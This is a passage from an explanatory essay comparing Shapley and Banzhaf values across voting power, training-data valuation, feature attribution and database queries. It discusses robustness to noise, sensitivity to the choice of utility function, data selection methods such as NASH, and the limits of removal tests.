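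They didn't test the Shapley value, so their result doesn't vindicate it. Straffin's model of a shared unknown probability gives a margin that hardly depends on the number of voters, which is closer to the data. But it makes a 95% landslide as likely as a near tie, and real two-party elections are rarely so lopsided. The data also come from mass elections, so they are only indirect evidence about how 27 ministers or a few hundred shareholders vote.

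### Judging rules without forecasting votes

Defenders of power indices reply that the indices are meant to assess rules, not forecast votes. On this view, the designers of a constitution should ignore current alliances, which may not last. Napel accepts that an index may be little help in predicting a particular decision, but considers it useful for comparing members' roles and finding who gains from a change of rules. Leech defends counting every combination of votes equally by arguing that each voter has the right to choose either way.

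Gelman and colleagues agree that a constitution shouldn't depend on temporary political patterns. Nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes to make up for being too reliably Republican to decide an election. But they point out that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. For example, it can let neighbours tend to vote alike. If this tendency appears in every electoral system they examined, a rule meant to last should take it into account.

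The reply is convincing against the complaint that an index ignores a particular friendship between two governments, but less so against a pattern found across decades and countries. It is also hard to reconcile with Leech's own test, which the Shapley value fails because it conflicts with evidence about who controls companies. By the same standard, evidence that voters don't act as if they were flipping coins can count against the Banzhaf value.

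## Differences in data valuation and model explanation

In a voting game, the voting rule fixes the value v of every coalition. In machine learning, the analyst has to choose v as well as the attribution, and the choice of v can matter more.

For training examples, v(S) depends on the learning algorithm and the measure of the trained model's performance. For database rows, the query determines v(S). For input features, the model is already trained and requires a value for every feature, so the analyst must decide what values to give the features outside S.

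Suppose a model uses only feature 1, and outputs 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. In the data, the two features always match and are on half the time. To explain an output of 1, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S are on, minus the overall average of 1/2. If the analyst fills in the features outside S at random, regardless of those in S, feature 1 scores 1/2 and feature 2 scores 0. If the analyst fills them in only from cases where the features in S are on, each feature scores 1/4, because knowing either one reveals the other.

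The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree in both games because there are only two players, so the difference comes entirely from v. The first method describes which features the model uses, and the second describes what can be learned about the output from each feature.

### Data Shapley and random training

In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Data Shapley, the Shapley value of training examples, and Ruoxi Jia and colleagues proposed the same idea. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an increasingly standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

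Most early experiments used logistic regression, which gives the same model every time it runs on the same data. Training a neural network usually doesn't, because it involves random choices such as which examples to process together. The accuracy of a network trained on S therefore varies from run to run, and so do any scores calculated from it.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, measured how much randomness in training changes the ranking of data points. They scored 20 small photographs, five of them with wrong labels, in five runs that differed only in that randomness. The average rank correlation between runs (1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones) was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

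Averaging several training runs for every S would reduce the noise but multiply the computation. Wang and Jia instead looked for the semivalue whose ranking can withstand the most noise.

### The safety margin

A semivalue's safety margin is the size of the smallest error in v that can remove or reverse one player's lead over another. The definition covers only pairs of players i and j for which v(S with i) − v(S with j), averaged over all coalitions S of s other players, is at least some positive number τ for every size s. Every semivalue ranks i above j in such a pair when v has no errors. Wang and Jia measure the size of an error as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the coalitions' values.

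In the earlier formula for the gap between two players' scores, each coalition S of s players has weight q_s = p_s + p_(s+1). Over all S, these weights add up to 1 for every semivalue, so the gap is always at least τ. An error of size e can change the gap by at most e√(2Σq_s²), where the sum runs over all S. The safety margin is therefore

τ/√(2Σq_s²)

Numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. They are equal for the Banzhaf value, so no semivalue has a larger safety margin. Any semivalue with the same safety margin has the same q_s as the Banzhaf value and always ranks the players in the same order.

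The table gives the results for 20 players. The last column gives the standard deviation of the error in the gap if every coalition value has an independent random error with standard deviation σ.

| Attribution | Safety margin | Random error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.71τ | 1.41σ |
| Shapley value | 9.2τ | 0.11σ |
| Banzhaf value | 362τ | 0.003σ |

Wang and Jia's formulas give margins √2 times as large, apparently because they don't account for an error that lowers the worth of i's coalitions and raises that of j's at the same time. The factor of √2 doesn't affect the comparison.

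The margin is a worst-case measure, as Wang and Jia acknowledge. It allows for errors that all push toward reversing the order of one pair of players. If the errors were independent, an exact Shapley ranking would also be fairly safe, since σ would have to be several times τ before the order of the pair was in much doubt.

The near-zero correlation for the Shapley value in the photograph experiment may therefore be due in good part to sampling. If an analyst trains m models in total, maximum sample reuse gives each Banzhaf estimate a noise variance of 4σ²/m. Estimating Shapley values from random orders gives 2nσ²/m, which is 1,000 times as large when n = 2,000 examples. Being able to reuse samples so simply is an advantage of the Banzhaf value that the safety margin doesn't measure.

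The margin also does not cover pairs where i contributes more than j at some coalition sizes and less at others. The Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank such a pair differently even when v has no noise.

### Tests of Data Banzhaf

Wang and Jia used neural networks to compare seven semivalues on 13 classification datasets. In one test, they trained a network on high-scoring examples more often than on low-scoring ones. The Banzhaf value gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of the 13 datasets. Its average lead over Data Shapley was a little under one percentage point.

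In another test, they gave 10% of the examples wrong labels, flagged the lowest-scoring 10%, and checked how many of the mislabelled examples were flagged. They report F1-scores, which combine the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. Flagging at random would give an F1-score of about 0.1.

Data Banzhaf came first on six of the 13 datasets, Data Shapley on three, a version of Beta Shapley on three and leave-one-out on one. Wang and Jia's claim that Data Banzhaf performed best overall is true by number of wins, but its average score was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for Data Shapley. It lost by larger margins than it won by, as on the wind dataset, where it scored 0.36 and Data Shapley 0.57.

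### Beta Shapley and weighted Banzhaf values

Yongchan Kwon and James Zou had already proposed Beta Shapley, a family of semivalues that can give more weight to small or large coalitions. Each member averages the derivative fᵢ(t) over the diagonal, as the Shapley value does, but weights the probabilities t by a beta distribution. The (4,1) version uses weights proportional to (1 − t)³, so coalitions contain a fifth of the other players on average. In the A-B-C game, it gives A a score of 1/3 and B and C 2/15 each.

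The argument for favouring small coalitions is that one more example matters most when there are few others, which makes differences between examples clearer. But a model trained on a handful of examples may be a poor guide to the full dataset. Wang and Jia also found Beta Shapley too numerically unstable to use on their datasets with 1,000 or more examples.

Weida Li and Yaoliang Yu proposed weighted Banzhaf values in 2023. These are the binomial semivalues, whose joining probability p need not be 1/2. The safety margin argument can support them if noise depends on the size of the training set. With independent errors, the weights that best protect the gap are inversely proportional to the variance of the errors. If each extra player reduces the variance by a fifth, the best q_s grows by a factor of 1.25 with each extra player, as it does when p = 5/9.

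The Banzhaf value is the most robust semivalue when nothing is known about the noise. An analyst who has measured the noise may be able to choose a semivalue that is more robust to it.

### Rankings under different measures of performance

The choice of performance measure, like random training, makes v uncertain. An analyst can measure the same classifier by its accuracy, its F1-score or its log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, tested how much the ranking of training examples depends on this choice. They took 100 training examples from each of eight datasets, used logistic regression throughout and sampled the same random orders for every measure.

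The table gives Kendall's correlation between the rankings based on accuracy and those based on the other two measures. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Dataset | Shapley, F1 | Banzhaf, F1 | Shapley, log loss | Banzhaf, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
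| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2D planes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

When the measure changes from accuracy to F1, the Banzhaf ranking is more stable than the Shapley ranking on seven of the eight datasets. On the credit data, the Shapley ranking partly reverses while the Banzhaf ranking hardly changes. But when the measure changes to log loss, the Shapley ranking is more stable on five datasets, and neither value is reliable.

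Tamine and colleagues use coalition size to explain the F1 results. They approximate measures such as accuracy and F1 using two simpler quantities, the rate of correct positive predictions and the rate of positive predictions overall. On the Titanic data, an example's contributions to these two quantities agree best at medium-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. On the breast cancer data, they agree at every size, so the choice of semivalue matters little. The analysis does not cover log loss.

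The reported figures for the overlap between top-ranked examples are hard to reconcile with the correlations. On the breast cancer data, the two Shapley rankings of 100 examples supposedly share only 45% of their top 50. That would require the rankings to order at least 750 pairs differently, but a correlation of 0.95 allows only about 124.

Changing the learning algorithm had a smaller effect. Across four datasets, the Spearman correlation between rankings from logistic regression and a small neural network, both scored by accuracy, ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 for the Shapley value and from 0.67 to 0.93 for the Banzhaf value.

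Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that analysts may not notice they are choosing how to value small coalitions. Ordinary linear regression with 100 variables has no unique solution when there are fewer than 100 records, so v(S) has no obvious value for coalitions smaller than that. The analyst could use a different kind of regression for them or treat them as worthless. The software package OpenDataVal ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default.

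In a dataset of 100 examples, coalitions of fewer than ten other examples have a tenth of the total weight in the Shapley value, but less than one part in 10¹⁷ in the Banzhaf value. Accordingly, Diehl and Wilson found that treating small coalitions as worthless hardly changed Banzhaf rankings but often changed Shapley rankings a great deal. In one credit dataset, the choice of cut-off for "small" could change a typical example's Shapley payment by about five times the average payment.

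The Banzhaf value had no such advantage when the relative cost of false alarms and missed cases was changed, or when the mean squared error was replaced with its square root. Taking a square root doesn't change which of two models is better, but it changes the size of the marginal contributions. This can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier three-player example, where two games with the same order of coalitions gave opposite rankings. Leave-one-out avoids this problem because its ranking depends only on the order of the values v(N without i).

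Across all the experiments, a filter that removes the bottom 10% of examples could keep or remove between 2% and 5% of examples, depending on the choice of v. Someone who wanted to favour certain data suppliers could calculate the scores under several reasonable versions of v and report the most favourable ones. Trying more performance measures takes little extra computation, because the same trained models can be scored again.

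### Choosing a training set

A common use of these scores is to train on only the k highest-scoring examples. Wang and colleagues note that some studies found this much better than choosing examples at random, while others found no benefit.

In one example, three clients hold data from three equally important sources. In the first case, each client holds a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both hold the first two sources, and client 3 holds the third. If v(S) is the share of sources that coalition S covers, every client has a Shapley value and a Banzhaf value of 1/3 in both cases. But clients 1 and 3 together cover two sources in the first case and all three in the second, so one can't tell from the scores whether they are a better choice than clients 1 and 2.

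Wang and colleagues prove that, if v can be any function, no test based only on Shapley values can compare two training sets better than random guessing in the worst case. The result also covers the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out. The scores may still be useful in practice, because real learning algorithms don't produce arbitrary games.

Choosing the examples with the highest scores does work in at least two situations. The first is a mixture of good and bad data, where replacing a bad example with a good one never makes the model worse. If there are k good examples, the k examples with the highest Shapley values form an optimal training set of that size. The second is a game where each example has a fixed quality and v(S) is an increasing function of the total quality in S.

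In both situations the better example dominates the worse one in every coalition. No semivalue can rank a dominated player above the player that dominates it, so without noise the Banzhaf value would do equally well. The theory therefore guarantees success mainly when the choice between the two values doesn't matter.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the failures to adding up scores. A set of examples that are all good at the same thing can have a high total score but leave other parts of the task uncovered. Their method, NASH, calculates separate scores for each test point or group of similar test points, then combines them with a function that gives less and less credit for covering the same point again.

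In the second case, clients 1 and 2 each score 1/2 on the first source and 1/2 on the second, while client 3 scores 1 on the third. Clients 1 and 2 together score 1, 1 and 0 on the three sources, and clients 1 and 3 together score 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Both pairs' scores add up to 2. But if we take the square root of each source's total before adding, clients 1 and 2 get 2 and clients 1 and 3 get about 2.41, so the method chooses clients 1 and 3, who cover all three sources.

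The theory behind NASH assumes that, for a given test point, each training example either never spoils a correct prediction or never fixes a wrong one. This is always true of nearest-neighbour classifiers with two labels, and Tian and colleagues found few violations in their experiments. They report that NASH substantially improves selection for little extra running time, with the Shapley value and with other semivalues. Their results suggest that how an analyst combines the scores can matter more than the choice of semivalue.

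### What the values guarantee in model explanation

In model explanation, features often push the output in different directions, so v isn't monotone. Naudot and colleagues show that this can make the scores uninformative. In one of their games, {1} and {2, 3} are worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Player 1 adds 1 to the empty coalition and subtracts 1 from {2, 3}, and these effects cancel. All three players have Shapley and Banzhaf values of 0, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a feature has no effect.

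In a monotone game, the Shapley and Banzhaf values each give at least one player a non-zero score unless every coalition is worth 0. If adding a player always strictly raises v, both also give each player a score with the same sign as its leave-one-out score. Without that condition, only leave-one-out is certain to show whether removing a feature from the full set would raise or lower v. Naudot and colleagues suggest using leave-one-out for decisions about individual features, and the Shapley or Banzhaf value to see more broadly how a feature behaves in different combinations.

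Their own examples of conflicting explanations compare the Shapley value with the Owen value, which first divides the total among groups of players and then divides each group's share among its members. In the A-B-C game, if B and C form a group, the Owen value gives A 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each, while the Shapley value gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each. In a fraud detector, one group might contain three signs of a suspicious login: an unusual location, a foreign internet address and a disguised connection. In another example, a classifier that predicts a disease from symptoms, the two values rank the symptoms differently.

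Marques-Silva and Huang object that Shapley explanations can conflict with formal definitions of which features are relevant. Under one such definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. For example, a classifier might output 1 only if feature 1 is off and feature 2 is on. If both are on, feature 2 is irrelevant because feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 0.

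Now let v(S) be the average output with the features in S fixed, minus the overall average. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the other, feature 1 has a Shapley value of −3/8 and feature 2 has 1/8. Feature 2 gets credit even though it is irrelevant because, when feature 1 is unknown, learning that feature 2 is on raises the expected output.

Naudot and colleagues agree with later work by Marques-Silva, Huang and Letoffe, which attributes the problem to v rather than the Shapley value. If v(S) is instead 1 when the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Switching to the Banzhaf value would not have helped, since it gives the same scores as the Shapley value in both games. The reply is convincing for people who want to know what guarantees an output, but those who want to know what changes the average prediction have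 no reason to abandon the original v.

### Trees, databases and repeated facts

In an early comparison on decision trees, Karczmarz and colleagues found that the Banzhaf value was much less sensitive to low numerical precision than the Shapley value. Wang and Jia cite this as support for their theorem. But rounding errors can arise while calculating the scores even when v is exact, so this advantage is somewhat different from the one in the theorem.

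In database queries, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank rows in the same order but give them very different proportions. Suppose a database has one row for a customer and ten rows for that customer's payments, and a query checks whether the customer has ever paid. The result is yes if the customer row and at least one payment row are present. The customer row has a Shapley value of 10/11 and each payment row has 1/110, a ratio of 100 to 1. The Banzhaf values are 1,023/1,024 and 1/1,024, a ratio of 1,023 to 1. Both values rank the customer row first, but a user who hides rows with scores below 0.005 would see the payment rows only when using the Shapley value.

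Repetition can also make the Shapley and Banzhaf values rank players differently. Suppose a language model's prompt states one fact in five places and another fact once. Including one or more copies of the first fact raises the model's score for its answer by 1, and including the second fact always adds 0.1. Each copy of the first fact has a Shapley value of 1/5, but a Banzhaf value of only 1/16, because it raises the score only when the other four are absent. The second fact has a value of 0.1 under both. The Shapley value therefore ranks each copy above the second fact, and the Banzhaf value ranks it below. The same reversal can happen with near-copies in a training set.

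### Removal tests

Researchers often compare attributions with the removal test that Bian and colleagues used, which removes the highest-scoring players first and measures how fast v falls. The prompt with the repeated fact shows how much the verdict can depend on the details:

| Passages removed | v with Shapley order | v with Banzhaf order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
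| 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf ranking does better if the test stops after four removals, and the Shapley ranking does much better if it stops after five.

The test's design can also favour some attributions. The test starts from the full group, so the first removal depends only on coalitions with one player missing, and no attribution can beat leave-one-out at that step. If the test instead adds players to the empty coalition, the best first choice is the player who achieves the most alone. Both versions leave out most of the coalitions that the Shapley and Banzhaf values average over.

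A removal test that uses the same v as the attribution can't reveal a bad choice of v either. In the example with two matching features, filling in absent features at random makes an explanation do worse on the test if it gives feature 2 any credit, while filling them in from matching cases makes the two features interchangeable.

The best defence of removal tests is that they sometimes measure exactly what the user wants. For example, a company that can store only half its data needs to know how well a model trained on the half it keeps will perform, regardless of what the scores mean. But then it makes sense to search for a good subset directly, as NASH does for training data and TreeGrad-Ranker does for features.

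Tests with planted errors avoid some of these problems because the right answer is known. But scores that are good at finding wrong labels may not be as good for other uses. On Wang and Jia's 13 datasets, Data Shapley was better on average at finding wrong labels, while Data Banzhaf gave higher average accuracy when the scores guided training.
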